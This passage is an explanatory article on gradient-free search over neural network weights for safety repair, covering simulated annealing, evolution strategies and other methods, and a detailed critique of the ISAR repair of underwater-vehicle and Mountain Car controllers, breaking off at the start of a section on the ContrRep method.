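# Gradient-free search over neural network weights for safety correction

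## What it means to search a network's weights without gradients

Gradient-free search over neural network weights is a family of methods for changing how a trained network behaves. A program randomly alters the weights, runs the altered network, scores its behaviour, and keeps or favours the alterations that scored well. It never computes the derivatives that ordinary training depends on. Most of these methods are older than deep learning. In 2009, Conn and colleagues wrote that such methods could handle a few hundred variables at most, which *Structured Evolution with Compact Architectures for Scalable Policy Optimization* (Choromanski, Rowland and colleagues, 2018) quotes as the conventional wisdom. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) describes a version that trains networks with billions of weights.

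One use of gradient-free search is to repair networks that behave unsafely. Repair means changing a trained network's weights to remove specified failures while keeping its correct behaviour. *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works* (Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a care robot that must reach a patient's bed within a time limit after an alarm. The robot succeeds from almost everywhere in the home, but loiters if it is in the kitchen when the alarm sounds. Engineers can adjust the network until the kitchen cases work, but may then find that the robot no longer reaches the bed from the living room. A failure like this, in a case that worked before the repair, is called a regression.

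### Weights, losses and gradients

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers called weights. Each unit multiplies its inputs by some of these weights, adds another (the bias), applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. θ is the list of all the weights, including biases, and d is the number of weights in it. A network with two inputs, three hidden units and one output has 13 weights, with six between the inputs and the hidden units, three between the hidden units and the output, and four biases.

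Training requires a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on a set of examples. For a network that labels images, the usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct label. When that probability rises from 0.30 to 0.31, the loss falls from 1.204 to 1.171. The gradient ∇L(θ) is a list of d slopes, one per weight, and each slope is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight alone increases. Backpropagation computes all d slopes in a single backward pass through the network. Training then takes a small step downhill, θ ← θ − α∇L(θ), where α is the step size or learning rate, and repeats this many thousands of times.

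Gradient-based training relies on small changes in the weights producing small changes in the loss. If an engineer replaces cross-entropy with accuracy, the share of images that the network labels correctly, a small change in the weights usually leaves the network's first choice of label the same, so accuracy does not change. Accuracy as a function of the weights therefore consists of flat regions separated by sudden jumps. Its slope is zero in the flat regions and undefined at the jumps, so the gradient provides no information about how to improve the weights. *Boiling Down Uncertainty* (2026) deals with the same difficulty in planning problems whose answers must be whole numbers.

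### Safety scores that have no useful gradient

Many scores that matter for safety are, like accuracy, flat almost everywhere. A common example is the number of tests that a controller passes in a simulator. The simulator adds a second obstacle because it is often a program that returns outcomes without derivatives. Backpropagation then cannot compute a gradient for the weights, even if the final score is smooth. Choromanski and colleagues point out that an engineer working with such a simulator, or with a real robot, has only noisy, resource-intensive evaluations.

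A verifier gives an even coarser answer. It is a program that tries to prove that a controller meets its requirement from every starting state in some region, and in Lu and colleagues' formulation it returns 1 if the proof succeeds and 0 otherwise. Their verifier is sound but incomplete, so a 1 guarantees that the controller meets the requirement throughout the region, but a 0 can mean either that the controller fails somewhere or that the proof technique was too weak.

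For language models, the score is often a person's or another model's rating of a whole answer. The network produces the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and because each token is a discrete choice, derivatives cannot be traced from the rating back to the weights. Malladi, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes*, list human preference scores and safety standards among the criteria that backpropagation cannot optimise.

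A search algorithm can treat each of these as a function R(θ) that takes a list of weights and returns one number to increase. The general name for this number is fitness, but it is usually called energy in work on simulated annealing and is called reward in work on language models.

### The search algorithms

The simplest search adds noise to the current weights and keeps the result if it scores higher.

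```
θ ← trained weights
repeat:
    ε ← random noise, one number per weight
    if R(θ + σε) > R(θ):  θ ← θ + σε
```

The number σ sets the size of the perturbation. *An Introduction to Zero-Order Optimization Techniques for Robotics* (Jordana, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this method greedy local search and distinguishes it from pure random search, which draws every candidate from the whole space regardless of earlier results. Under mild conditions, pure random search eventually reaches the best possible point, but the number of evaluations it needs grows exponentially with the number of variables. Repair normally starts from a network that already does most things right, so searching near it is the natural choice.

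Greedy search stops at the first candidate that has no better neighbor. Simulated annealing sometimes accepts a worse candidate so that it can escape such points. *Optimization by Simulated Annealing* (Kirkpatrick, Gelatt and Vecchi, 1983) adapted the technique from a method for simulating physical systems.

```
θ ← trained weights;  τ ← starting temperature
repeat:
    θ' ← θ + σε
    Δ ← R(θ') − R(θ)
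    if Δ ≥ 0, or else with probability exp(Δ/τ):  θ ← θ'
    τ ← cτ        (c slightly below 1)
```

Annealing has a 37% chance of accepting a step that lowers the score by 0.1 when the temperature τ is 0.1, and a 0.7% chance once τ has fallen to 0.02. (Lu and colleagues print the exponent with a minus sign, which would give probabilities above 1 when the goal is to raise the score.) The rule also accepts steps that leave the score unchanged, so annealing moves at random through regions where the score is flat, while greedy search stays where it is.

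Particle swarm optimisation moves many candidates at once. In 1995 Kennedy and Eberhart, in *Particle Swarm Optimization*, derived it from simulations of flocking birds.

```
place N particles x_1 … x_N with velocities v_1 … v_N
repeat, for each particle i:
    v_i ← v_i + 2·r1·(p_i − x_i) + 2·r2·(g − x_i)
    x_i ← x_i + v_i
    update p_i, the best point particle i has visited,
       and g, the best point any particle has visited
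```

Here r1 and r2 are fresh random numbers between 0 and 1. The factor of 2 makes a particle overshoot its target about half the time. When Kennedy and Eberhart removed the old velocity from the formula, the swarm became quite ineffective at finding the best point. Later variants multiply that velocity by an inertia weight, which balances wide exploration against fine search near good points, according to IEEE's *Particle swarm optimization*. One of the first tests used the 13-weight neural network described above. A swarm of 20 particles trained it to compute "exclusive or" in an average of 30.7 iterations, or roughly 600 evaluations.

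Differential evolution takes its step sizes from the population. Storn and Price designed it for objective functions that have no derivative (*Differential Evolution*, 1997).

```
start with a population x_1 … x_N        (N at least 4)
repeat, for each i:
    pick three other members a, b, c at random
    m ← a + F·(b − c)
    u ← copy of x_i, taking each weight from m with probability CR
        (and at least one weight in any case)
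    if R(u) > R(x_i):  x_i ← u
```

The difference b − c is large while the members are far apart, so the search ranges widely, and the steps shrink without any schedule as the members gather around a good region. Storn and Price included a staircase function of five variables in their tests because its plateaus are difficult for many optimisers. Differential evolution solved it in 849 evaluations on average, adaptive simulated annealing in 354, and an annealed version of the older Nelder–Mead method in 90,258. Only differential evolution found the minimum in all ten test problems, though none had more than 30 variables.

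Evolution strategies (ES) combine all the perturbations, each in proportion to its score, rather than keeping only the best one. *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho and colleagues, 2017) popularized the version below.

```
θ ← trained weights
repeat:
    draw noise ε_1 … ε_N, each with one number per weight
    R_i ← R(θ + σε_i)  for every i
    θ ← θ + α · (1/(Nσ)) · (R_1ε_1 + … + R_Nε_N)
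```

### The smoothed objective

It is not obvious why a score-weighted average of random noise should point anywhere useful. The explanation is that ES climbs a different function from R, the average score over perturbed copies of the network:

J(θ) = E[R(θ + σε)]

The noise ε consists of d independent draws from the standard bell curve, and E denotes the average over all such draws. This smoothed objective has a gradient everywhere, even where R has none. To see this, write z = θ + σε for the perturbed weights. Then J(θ) = ∫ R(z) p(z; θ) dz, where p is a bell curve centred on θ with standard deviation σ. The weights θ have left the troublesome function R and now appear only in p, which is smooth. The gradient of p with respect to θ is p·(z − θ)/σ². Putting that under the integral and substituting σε for z − θ gives

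∇J(θ) = E[R(θ + σε) ε] / σ

The right-hand side contains scores and noise, but no derivative of R. The step is valid for any bounded score, such as a pass rate. The last line of the ES loop estimates this average from N draws and takes a step uphill.

Zeroth-order optimisation arrives at nearly the same formula from another direction. It estimates a slope by comparing the score on either side of the current weights. Because the bell curve is symmetric, −ε is exactly as likely as ε, and averaging the formula above over both gives

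∇J(θ) = E[(R(θ + σε) − R(θ − σε)) ε] / (2σ)

One draw of the quantity inside the average, divided by 2σ, is the two-point zeroth-order estimate. Malladi and colleagues use one such estimate per step by default, while ES averages over a population. Salimans and colleagues also draw their noise in mirrored pairs, so the two families differ little. For a smooth score and a tiny σ, the estimate averages out to the ordinary gradient of R. For any larger σ, it estimates the gradient of a smoothed objective, as *Zeroth-Order Sharpness-Aware Learning with Exponential Tilting* (2025) explains.

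Subtracting the unperturbed score R(θ) from every R(θ + σε) also leaves the estimate's average unchanged, since the noise averages to zero, and it usually makes the estimate vary less. Choromanski and colleagues show that neither this one-sided difference nor the mirrored pair is always better. At an equal number of evaluations, the one-sided difference has the smaller error on a linear function, while the mirrored pair has no error at the minimum of a symmetric, bowl-shaped function.

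The weights that maximise the smoothed score J may not maximise the original score R. Choromanski and colleagues note that the highest value of J never exceeds the highest value of R, that nothing guarantees the two peaks lie close together, and that smoothing favours broad, flat optima. Jordana and colleagues plot a function with a deep, narrow minimum and a shallower, wide one, and after Gaussian smoothing the two look about equally good. Similarly, repaired weights that pass every test but fail after slight changes would get a low smoothed score. An engineer may well welcome a penalty on such fragile repairs, but avoiding them is a different goal from passing the tests.

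### A worked example

Suppose a network has a single weight w, and its score is 1 if w exceeds 1 and 0 otherwise. If w starts at 0.5, the score and its slope are both 0, so gradient descent would never change w.

Adding noise of size σ = 0.5 to w gives a perturbed weight of 0.5 + 0.5ε, which exceeds 1 when ε exceeds 1. The smoothed score is the probability of this happening, which is 0.159 when ε is drawn from a standard bell curve. Its slope is the height of the bell curve at 1, which is 0.242, divided by σ, or 0.484. With a learning rate of 0.5 and exact slopes, the first step takes w to 0.742, where the slope is 0.698, and the second takes it to 1.091, past the threshold. The smoothed score is then only 0.57, so further steps keep moving w farther above the threshold.

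In practice the search has to estimate the slope from samples. About 84% of single draws score 0 and contribute nothing, and the rest contribute about 3.05 each on average. The standard deviation of a one-draw estimate is 1.17, more than twice the slope itself, and it takes 100 draws to bring the error down to about 0.12. The choice of σ matters even more:

| σ | Smoothed score at w = 0.5 | Slope |
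|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0000003 | 0.000015 |
| 0.25 | 0.023 | 0.216 |
| 0.5 | 0.159 | 0.484 |
| 2 | 0.401 | 0.193 |

The slope is steepest when σ equals the distance to the threshold. At σ = 0.1 the gradient still exists in theory, but only about one perturbation in 3.5 million scores above zero, so a search of realistic length would return only zeros. Smoothing therefore makes a flat score searchable only if some perturbations reach a region with a different score. Salimans and colleagues encountered this problem on Atari, where randomly perturbed networks for some games tended to take the same action whatever the screen showed. They had to change how the network normalised its internal signals before ES could match policy gradient methods on most of the games.

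### Randomising the actions, or softening the score

A non-differentiable objective does not by itself require gradient-free search. Reinforcement learning, the standard way to train a network from rewards, copes with such objectives as well, and it does so by randomising what the network does instead of what its weights are. *Smooth Exploration for Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) puts the two options side by side for a controller μ that maps a state s to an action a:

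- action noise: a = μ(s; θ) + ε, with a fresh ε at every time step
- weight noise: a = μ(s; θ + ε), with one ε for the whole episode

Suppose the weight w in the example above controls whether a vehicle brakes, and braking scores 1. If the vehicle brakes at random with probability 1/(1 + exp(−(w − 1)/0.5)), which rises smoothly with w, then at w = 0.5 the average score is 0.269 and its slope is 0.393. This slope exists without perturbing the weight or differentiating the score. In general the slope is E[R(a) ∇log p(a; θ)], where p(a; θ) is the probability that the network gives to the actions a. The algebra is the same as for ES, with the network's distribution over actions replacing the bell curve over weights. Backpropagation supplies ∇log p, so this approach needs derivatives of the network but not of the simulator or the judge.

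*Zeroth-Order Optimization is Secretly Single-Step Policy Optimization* (Qiu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) proves that the one-sided zeroth-order estimate equals, term by term, the policy gradient estimator REINFORCE with R(θ) subtracted as a baseline. The equality holds for a reinforcement learning problem that lasts one step and whose action is the choice of an entire weight vector near θ.

In practice, the two differ in whether they add noise to the actions or to the weights. Salimans and colleagues compare the variance of the resulting estimates, assuming that the final return depends only weakly on any single action. With action noise, the variance grows almost in proportion to the number of time steps, because every step adds its own randomness. With weight noise, it does not depend on the number of steps, which favours ES when episodes are long and actions have lasting effects. However,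 the weight perturbation has d components, and exploration becomes harder as d grows. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applies the argument to language models, where a single reward arrives after a whole response.

Some reinforcement learning methods do need smoothness. Deterministic policy gradient methods differentiate an estimate of future reward with respect to the action, and *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) explains that this derivative can be undefined when rewards are sparse or discrete. The paper's proposed remedy is again to average over Gaussian noise.

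The other way around the problem is to use a differentiable surrogate, a smooth score that tends to improve when the real one does. Cross-entropy, for example, is a surrogate for accuracy. To test how much the surrogate helps, Malladi and colleagues ran their zeroth-order method, MeZO, on both kinds of objective. They used four text classification tasks with a model of 350 million weights and one question-answering task, SQuAD, with a model of 13 billion. SQuAD was scored by F1, which measures overlap with the reference answer.

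| Task | Before tuning | MeZO on accuracy or F1 | MeZO on cross-entropy | Backpropagation on cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 79.0 | 92.7 | 93.3 | 93.9 |
| SST-5 | 35.5 | 48.9 | 53.2 | 55.9 |
| SNLI | 50.2 | 82.7 | 83.0 | 88.7 |
| TREC | 32.0 | 68.6 | 94.3 | 97.3 |
| SQuAD | 46.2 | 78.5 | 84.7 | 84.2 |

Searching directly on the flat score raised every figure well above its starting point. Yet searching on the surrogate gave better accuracy or F1 on all five tasks, by 26 points on TREC, even though the direct search was optimizing those same metrics. These tasks have known right answers, so cross-entropy can be computed directly. Free-form replies rated by a judge have no such answers, so a surrogate for the rating would have to be built and could be wrong.

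A verifier's verdict on a controller is hard to optimize directly. It applies to the weights over a whole region of starting states, so there is no sampled action to reward, and a verdict of 0 doesn't show how close the proof came to succeeding. Lu and colleagues instead search using signal temporal logic (STL) robustness, a graded score from simulated runs that measures by how much a trajectory meets or misses its requirement. They use the verifier only for checks before and after the repair.

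## Repairing an underwater vehicle's controller by simulated annealing

Lu and colleagues call their repair method Incremental Simulated Annealing Repair (ISAR). They test it mainly on the controller of a simulated underwater vehicle that scans a pipe, a challenge problem from DARPA, the US military's research agency. A longer journal version, *Repairing neural network-based control policies with safety preservation* (Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2025), compares ISAR with five other methods.

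The controller receives measurements of the vehicle's heading relative to the pipe and its distance from the pipe, and returns the angle by which the vehicle should turn. Its network has two hidden layers of 32 units each, with 96 weights into the first, 1,056 into the second and 33 into the output, for a total of 1,185.

### Scoring a trajectory

The vehicle must stay between 10 and 50 metres from the pipe for 30 seconds. Signal temporal logic expresses this as "at every time t from 0 to 30, y_t > 10 and y_t < 50", where y_t is the distance at time t. STL robustness turns the rule into a number by replacing "and" with the smaller of two margins and "at every time" with the smallest margin over the whole run:

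ρ = min over t of min(y_t − 10, 50 − y_t)

A vehicle whose closest approach to the pipe is 11.2 metres has a robustness of 1.2. If its closest approach is 9.8 metres, its robustness is −0.2, however far from the pipe it stays for the rest of the run. For a rule that something must happen eventually, robustness is the largest margin over time instead of the smallest.

The vehicle starts 12 to 22 metres from the pipe and moves at 0.4855 metres per second, so it covers less than 15 metres in 30 seconds. It therefore can't reach the 50-metre limit and can fail only by coming too close. The original controller's failures were small. In regions with failures, the vehicle came too close by an average of 0.24 metres when it began from the region's worst sampled start.

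### Repair with preservation

Ideally, a repair would make the controller succeed from as many failing starts as possible, on the condition that it still succeeds from every start where it did before. Lu and colleagues call this the repair with preservation problem. It always has a solution, because the original weights satisfy the condition.

No program can test the infinitely many possible starts, so Lu and colleagues divide the starting distances and headings into 2,000 rectangular regions, each covering 0.1 metres and one degree. They simulate 100 random starts from each region and also run the verifier Verisig on the region. Verifiers of this type compute a set that contains every trajectory the controller could produce from the region, then check whether the whole set obeys the rule. The verifier has to approximate the network's nonlinear functions, so the set also includes trajectories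 the controller can't produce, and a proof can fail even when every real trajectory is safe.

ISAR protects the 141 regions where the original controller passed verification and tries to repair the 896 that contained at least one failing start. At the outset, it does neither for the remaining 963, which were neither verified nor known to contain a failing start. Nearly half of the starting regions are therefore outside the preservation condition, even though the controller probably handles most of them correctly.

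Santa Cruz, Ferlez and Shoukry (2021) had already worked on a version of the preservation problem, although Lu and colleagues write in the journal version that no earlier research on repairing neural controllers had addressed it. Santa Cruz and colleagues observe that changing even a few neurons generally affects a network's response everywhere, so a local fix can undo an existing safety guarantee. Their algorithm repairs behaviour at one known failing state without violating safety on a separate set of states. It uses convex optimisation, which is far more predictable than random search, but it requires a special architecture called a two-level lattice. ISAR's advance is that it handles many failing regions in an ordinary network.

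### The energy function

ISAR works on one failing region at a time. Its score, or energy, has one term for that region and one for everything it must protect:

e(θ) = average of ρ over the region's failing starts + λ · average of log ρ over the protected starts

Lu and colleagues set the balance factor λ to 1. The logarithm acts as a barrier because it falls steeply as a protected start approaches failure. It is undefined for negative values, so the program substitutes a large negative floor; Lu and colleagues suggest −1000. There are initially 14,100 protected starts, 100 in each of the 141 verified regions, and the program averages the logarithm over all of them.

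| Robustness of one protected start | Its logarithm | Its contribution to the energy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.00005 |
| 0.01 | −4.61 | −0.0003 |
| below 0 | −1000 (the floor) | −0.071 |

The barrier gives little reward for widening a margin that is already large. Doubling a robustness of 2 adds only 0.69 to the logarithm, while shrinking it to 0.01 subtracts 5.3. But because of the averaging, even a failure at one protected start worsens the energy by only about 0.071. Annealing begins at temperature 1, where it accepts a loss of that size 93% of the time. A repair could also more than offset the loss by raising the failing region's average robustness by 10 centimetres. The barrier therefore discourages such failures but can't enforce the preservation condition.

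ISAR therefore adds a separate check that rejects any candidate under which a protected start fails, whatever its energy.

### The search

With the settings used for the vehicle, the algorithm is as follows.

```
verify all regions; simulate 100 random starts in each
protected ← regions with a proof
failed ← regions with a failing start, highest total robustness first
repeat until progress stalls:
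    take the first region in failed;  τ ← 1
    repeat 100 times:
        θ' ← θ + 0.01·ε
        Δ ← e(θ') − e(θ)
        if Δ ≥ 0, or else with probability exp(Δ/τ):
            if every protected start succeeds under θ':  θ ← θ'
        τ ← 0.95·τ
    if θ has changed:
        simulate the starts in failed again
        move regions with no failing start from failed to protected
        re-sort failed
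verify all regions again
```

ISAR sorts the regions by robustness, highest first, because those should be the easiest to fix. All regions share the same weights, so a change that fixes one often fixes others, and ISAR re-tests every failing region after each round of annealing. On the vehicle, seven rounds repaired 730 regions. At 100 candidates per round, the search tried no more than 700 new sets of weights.

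The temperature restarts at 1 each round and ends near 0.006. It takes 45 steps to fall to 0.1, so for much of a round the search readily accepts candidates whose average robustness is several centimetres worse. The loop does not run the verifier because it is much slower than simulation. If a protected region fails the final verification, Lu and colleagues suggest sampling more starts from it or increasing λ, though neither test case required this.

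Both versions of the paper print the acceptance rule with the wrong sign, as exp(−Δ/τ) instead of exp(Δ/τ). A program with the printed sign would typically compare the result with a random number between 0 and 1 and accept every worse step, so neither the energy nor the temperature would affect which candidates it accepted. ISAR would become a random walk restricted to weights that keep the protected starts succeeding, and annealing without protection would become an unrestricted one. The experiments are unlikely to have used the printed sign, since the unprotected version nearly tripled the vehicle's average robustness. It remains possible, because the original failures were only about 24 centimetres deep and a chance drift towards wider turns could have fixed many regions together. Lu and colleagues have published their code, so anyone can check the sign.

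### Results

The second test case is Mountain Car, a standard control problem in which an underpowered car must climb out of a valley within 110 seconds. The car has to back up the opposite slope first to gain momentum. Its controller has two hidden layers of 16 units and 337 weights in total. The car's possible starting positions and speeds are divided into 900 regions.

Lu and colleagues compared ISAR with unprotected annealing, which has neither the barrier nor the extra check, and with gradient ascent on a smoothed version of the same energy.

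| | Verified | No proof, no failure found | Failure found | Verified regions broken | Failed regions repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Vehicle**, before repair | 141 | 963 | 896 | | |
| Gradient ascent | 141 | 963 | 896 | 0 | 0 |
| Unprotected annealing | 132 | 1,702 | 166 | 9 | 730 (81.4%) |
| ISAR | 173 | 1,661 | 166 | 0 | 730 (81.4%) |
| **Mountain Car**, before repair | 366 | 11 | 523 | | |
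| Gradient ascent | 366 | 11 | 523 | 0 | 0 |
| Unprotected annealing | 485 | 52 | 363 | 29 | 189 (36.1%) |
| ISAR | 469 | 21 | 410 | 0 | 123 (23.5%) |

A region counts as repaired when none of its 100 sampled starts fails. On the vehicle, the number of verified regions rose by only 32, from 7.1% to 8.7% of all starting regions, so at least 698 of the 730 repairs have no proof. If 3% of the starts in a region still failed, 100 random samples would miss all of them about 5% of the time. The real risk is somewhat higher, because ISAR draws its samples once and then chooses weights that succeed on them. On Mountain Car, by comparison, at least 102 of the 123 repaired regions also passed verification.

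A "broken" region is one that no longer passes verification, which can happen without any failure. After unprotected annealing on the vehicle, 166 regions contained a failing start, exactly the number left over from the original 896, so none of the nine broken regions can have contained a sampled failure. They had lost their proofs, which matters if a safety case depends on those proofs, but the vehicle may still have behaved correctly from every start in these regions.

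On Mountain Car, unprotected annealing damaged regions that had already been verified. It left 334 of the original failing regions unrepaired, but 363 regions contained failures afterwards, so 29 had begun to fail. Before annealing, only 11 regions had neither a proof nor a known failure, so at least 18 of the 29 must have been verified.

The same arithmetic shows regressions in ISAR's own result. It repaired 123 of the 523 failing regions, which leaves 400, but 410 contained failures at the end. All 366 verified regions still passed, so the ten newly failing regions must be among the 11 that ISAR did not protect. The counts support Lu and colleagues' description of ISAR as preserving verified behaviour, but not the broader claim in the preprint's introduction that such a repair will not introduce any new erroneous behaviours. An engineer could reduce these regressions by also protecting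 the sampled starts in unproven regions, but this would require more simulations and restrict the search further.

On the underwater vehicle, ISAR repaired as many regions as the unprotected search and reached a slightly higher average robustness (4.51 against 4.27). This fits the design of the barrier, which rewards wider margins. On Mountain Car, ISAR repaired 66 fewer regions than the unprotected search. Lu and colleagues attribute the difference to Mountain Car being a harder task, which requires more dissimilar behaviour from different starts. They report one repaired controller per method, and because the search is random, small differences could change in another run.

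### Whether annealing beats gradients

Lu and colleagues' experiment doesn't establish that the energy has many poor local optima and that annealing can escape them, which they conclude from the failure of gradient ascent. They ran gradient ascent with three step sizes, 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001, and rejected any step that made a protected start fail. In the preprint, they report that it could not find new weights without making at least one protected start fail.

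At a local optimum the gradient is zero, so a step would barely change the weights and would not make any protected start unsafe. A rejected step therefore suggests that the step was too long. Robustness changes continuously with this network's weights, so a short enough step would keep every protected start with a positive margin safe. Optimisers that use barriers usually shorten a rejected step until it is acceptable, but the gradient version of ISAR did not.

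The accept-or-reject rule also puts gradient ascent at a disadvantage. After a rejection the weights are unchanged, so gradient ascent computes the same gradient and proposes the same rejected step. Annealing draws new noise, so it tries a different candidate each time, up to 100 times per round. A fair test would have allowed gradient ascent to shorten its steps, or to run without protection as annealing did.

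The journal version gives direct evidence that gradients can repair this controller. STLGym, a reinforcement learning method, uses STL robustness as the reward. F-MDP does the same but gives the network an extra input that summarises the history, such as whether the vehicle has entered the zone between 10 and 13 metres. Lu and colleagues ran both with three standard reinforcement learning algorithms (A2C, PPO and SAC), which all compute the network's gradients by backpropagation. The percentages below are shares of failed regions repaired.

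| | Vehicle | Mountain Car |
|---|---|---|
| STLGym with A2C | 81.3% | 11.1% |
| STLGym with PPO | 69.5% | 6.5% |
| STLGym with SAC | almost no change | 23.9% |
| F-MDP with A2C | 70.5% | 11.5% |
| F-MDP with PPO | 80.2% | 6.5% |
| F-MDP with SAC | almost no change | 27.3% |
| ISAR | 81.4% | 23.5% |

The best gradient-based result is about two regions short of ISAR's 730 on the vehicle and exceeds ISAR's result on Mountain Car. However, the gradient-based methods were worse at preserving regions that had already been verified. They trained only from failing starts, and on the vehicle the regions that lost their proofs were those farthest from the failures. On Mountain Car, SAC with STLGym lost 89.1% of the verified regions. On the vehicle, F-MDP with A2C or PPO considerably enlarged the verified area overall, though some of the original proofs were lost.

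The comparison therefore mixes two differences, since ISAR both searches without gradients and protects verified regions. No experiment combined A2C or PPO with ISAR's barrier and its check on protected starts, so ISAR's advantage in preservation could come entirely from the protection. The task also did not require a gradient-free method, because ISAR never searches on the verifier's verdict and the vehicle's robustness is computed from known equations and a smooth network. Annealing was convenient because it needed no softened score and could discard harmful candidates.

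### Repair by exact optimisation and by imitation

*Local Repair of Neural Networks Using Optimization* (Majd, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) applies mixed-integer repair, rather than random search or gradient descent, to networks of ReLU units. These units pass positive values on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero, and a binary variable records whether each unit is on or off for each sample. A solver chooses new weights for one layer that minimise the error on the original training data, while linear constraints keep the network's outputs within safe limits. Repairing several layers at once would multiply unknown weights together and make the problem much harder.

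Any solution satisfies the constraints at the sampled inputs, but may violate them at inputs between the samples. In *Safe Robot Learning in Assistive Devices through Neural Network Repair*, Majd, Clark and colleagues (2023) used 150 samples to repair the controller of a powered lower-leg prosthesis, a network with three hidden layers of 32 units. A volunteer then walked on the device for ten minutes with the repaired network, a kind of physical test that ISAR has not had.

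The constraints apply to individual outputs, but the vehicle's rule concerns the consequences of 30 successive turns. Lu and colleagues therefore used model predictive control (MPC), which plans a sequence of actions with the equations of motion, to produce examples of successful runs. Both the mixed-integer method and minimally deviating repair used these examples. The latter retrains all the layers to imitate the planner while staying close to the original controller. Majd, Clark and colleagues (2024) have since proposed a more direct remedy, which applies the safety constraints to a predictive model's estimates of an action's effects.

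On the underwater vehicle, both imitation methods repaired fewer regions than ISAR but broke no verified ones. At least for this test case, that contradicts the journal version's statement that only ISAR made repairs while preserving all proofs. On Mountain Car, the mixed-integer method repaired 4.8% of failed regions but broke 89.1% of verified ones, and minimally deviating repair fixed 6.7% but broke 91.3%.

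The Mountain Car result is a weak test of either method, because the planner rescued only two failing starts and the networks had just 220 data points to learn from. Lu and colleagues also restricted the mixed-integer method to the last layer, which holds 17 of Mountain Car's 337 weights. No ReLU unit follows that layer, so the problem has no integer variables and becomes an ordinary quadratic program. When Majd and colleagues repaired different layers of a small network that rotates points, repairing the last layer left the largest errors and repairing the first left the smallest.

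### Shielding

A shield overrides unsafe actions while the system runs, without changing the network's weights. The shield in the journal comparison predicts where the controller's next action could lead and substitutes an action from an MPC planner if it predicts a violation. The network's faults remain, so they reappear if an engineer reuses it without the shield.

Lu and colleagues tested the shield on ten starts per region. It turned 4.9% of the vehicle's successful starts into failures, and it wrongly intervened in 41.8% of Mountain Car's successful starts, because its predictions became unreliable over long runs. In *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025) describe a related weakness in classical shields, which rely on fixed assumptions about the environment and cannot adapt when those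 assumptions fail.

The journal version gives inconsistent figures for how many failures the shield corrected. For the vehicle, the share is 26.6% in one passage but 5.3% (471 of 8,910 failing starts) in another. For Mountain Car, the figures are 3.1% and 2 of 8,173. The Mountain Car total is also doubtful, because it implies only 827 successful starts when the 366 verified regions alone should have supplied 3,660. ISAR corrected 81.9% of failing starts for the vehicle and 15.1% for Mountain Car, more than the shield on either set of figures, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

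### What the repair costs

ISAR's search on the vehicle took 26 minutes. Without protection it took 27 seconds, because the program did not have to simulate thousands of protected starts for every candidate. Verification took far longer. At an average of 233 seconds per region, one pass over 2,000 regions requires about 130 processor-hours, and ISAR makes one pass before the repair and another after it. Lu and colleagues spread this work over 40 processors, so each pass takes a little over three hours. The journal version reports 360 seconds per region, or 200 processor-hours per pass.

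The Mountain Car controller has fewer than a third as many weights, yet verification took about 1,960 seconds per region and 490 processor-hours per pass. Lu and colleagues attribute this to its longer run of 110 seconds. For controllers of this size, the number of weights is a poor predictor of total computing time.

The journal version also derives that the search takes computation proportional to Q·K·M²·T·(P·N² + C). Q is the number of candidates per round, K the number of samples per region, M the number of regions and T the length of a run. P is the number of layers, N their maximum width and C the computation needed to simulate one step of the system's motion. Making the layers ten times as wide would make each pass through the network take about 100 times as much computation.

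This formula treats Q as fixed, so it gives the computation needed to try 100 candidates in a larger network, but not how many candidates the search would need there. ISAR's results come from networks of 337 and 1,185 weights, so they provide no evidence about how many a larger network would need.

The number of regions may become a problem even if the network stays small. Both test cases vary only two starting quantities. If the vehicle's starting speed also varied and were split into 20 intervals, there would be 40,000 regions. Each verification pass would take about 2,600 processor-hours, assuming the same processor time per region, and the M² term would increase 400-fold.

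ISAR also requires equations of motion that the verifier can analyse. For systems whose equations are unknown, *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (2025) proposes monitoring the controller in operation and retraining it on the violations. Engineers who have a simulator but no usable equations can still run the annealing loop, using test results instead of proofs to decide which behaviour to protect.

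## Repairing industrial controllers from pass-or-fail simulation tests

In *Search-Based Repair of DNN Controllers of AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) present ContrRep, a method for repairing controllers of machines that engineers can simulate but not describe with usable equations. They test it on two car systems modelled in Simulink, a standard industrial simulation tool. One is an adaptive cruise control, in which a neural network sets the car's acceleration. The other is a fuel controller developed by Toyota, in which a network controls the engine's mixture of air and fuel.

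Methods for repairing image classifiers start from images with known correct labels, but a controller's decisions have no such labels. Nobody can tell from a single command to accelerate gently whether it was right, because its effect depends on what happens next. A simulator can, however, show whether the whole system met its requirement. Throughout a 50-second run, the cruise control must keep the car's speed below a limit, and the gap to the car ahead must be at least a fixed safe distance plus 1.4 times the car's speed. The fuel controller must keep the air-to-fuel ratio within 20% of a reference value for 30 seconds.

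### Why the plant blocks the gradient

Engineers call the machine under control the plant. Let c_t be the network's command at time t, and let ρ be the run's STL robustness, the margin by which it meets or misses the requirement. By the chain rule, the gradient that a repair would need is

dρ/dθ = sum over t of (dρ/dc_t) · (∂c_t/∂θ)

Backpropagation through the network computes the second factor. Calculating the first, the effect of one command on everything that follows, requires derivatives of the plant. Lyu and colleagues treat the plant as a black box because its dynamics may be complex and it may contain other companies' confidential components.

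Reinforcement learning would still be possible, since it needs no derivatives of the plant. Lyu and colleagues compare ContrRep only with a faster version of itself, so their experiments don't show whether it is better than reinforcement learning on these systems.

### Searching a few suspect weights

ContrRep assumes that a few badly set weights cause the failures. It changes only the weights that a separate fault localisation method flags as suspect. Each of these can move between half and twice its current value, so it can't change sign. For example, a weight of −1 can take values from −2 to −0.5.

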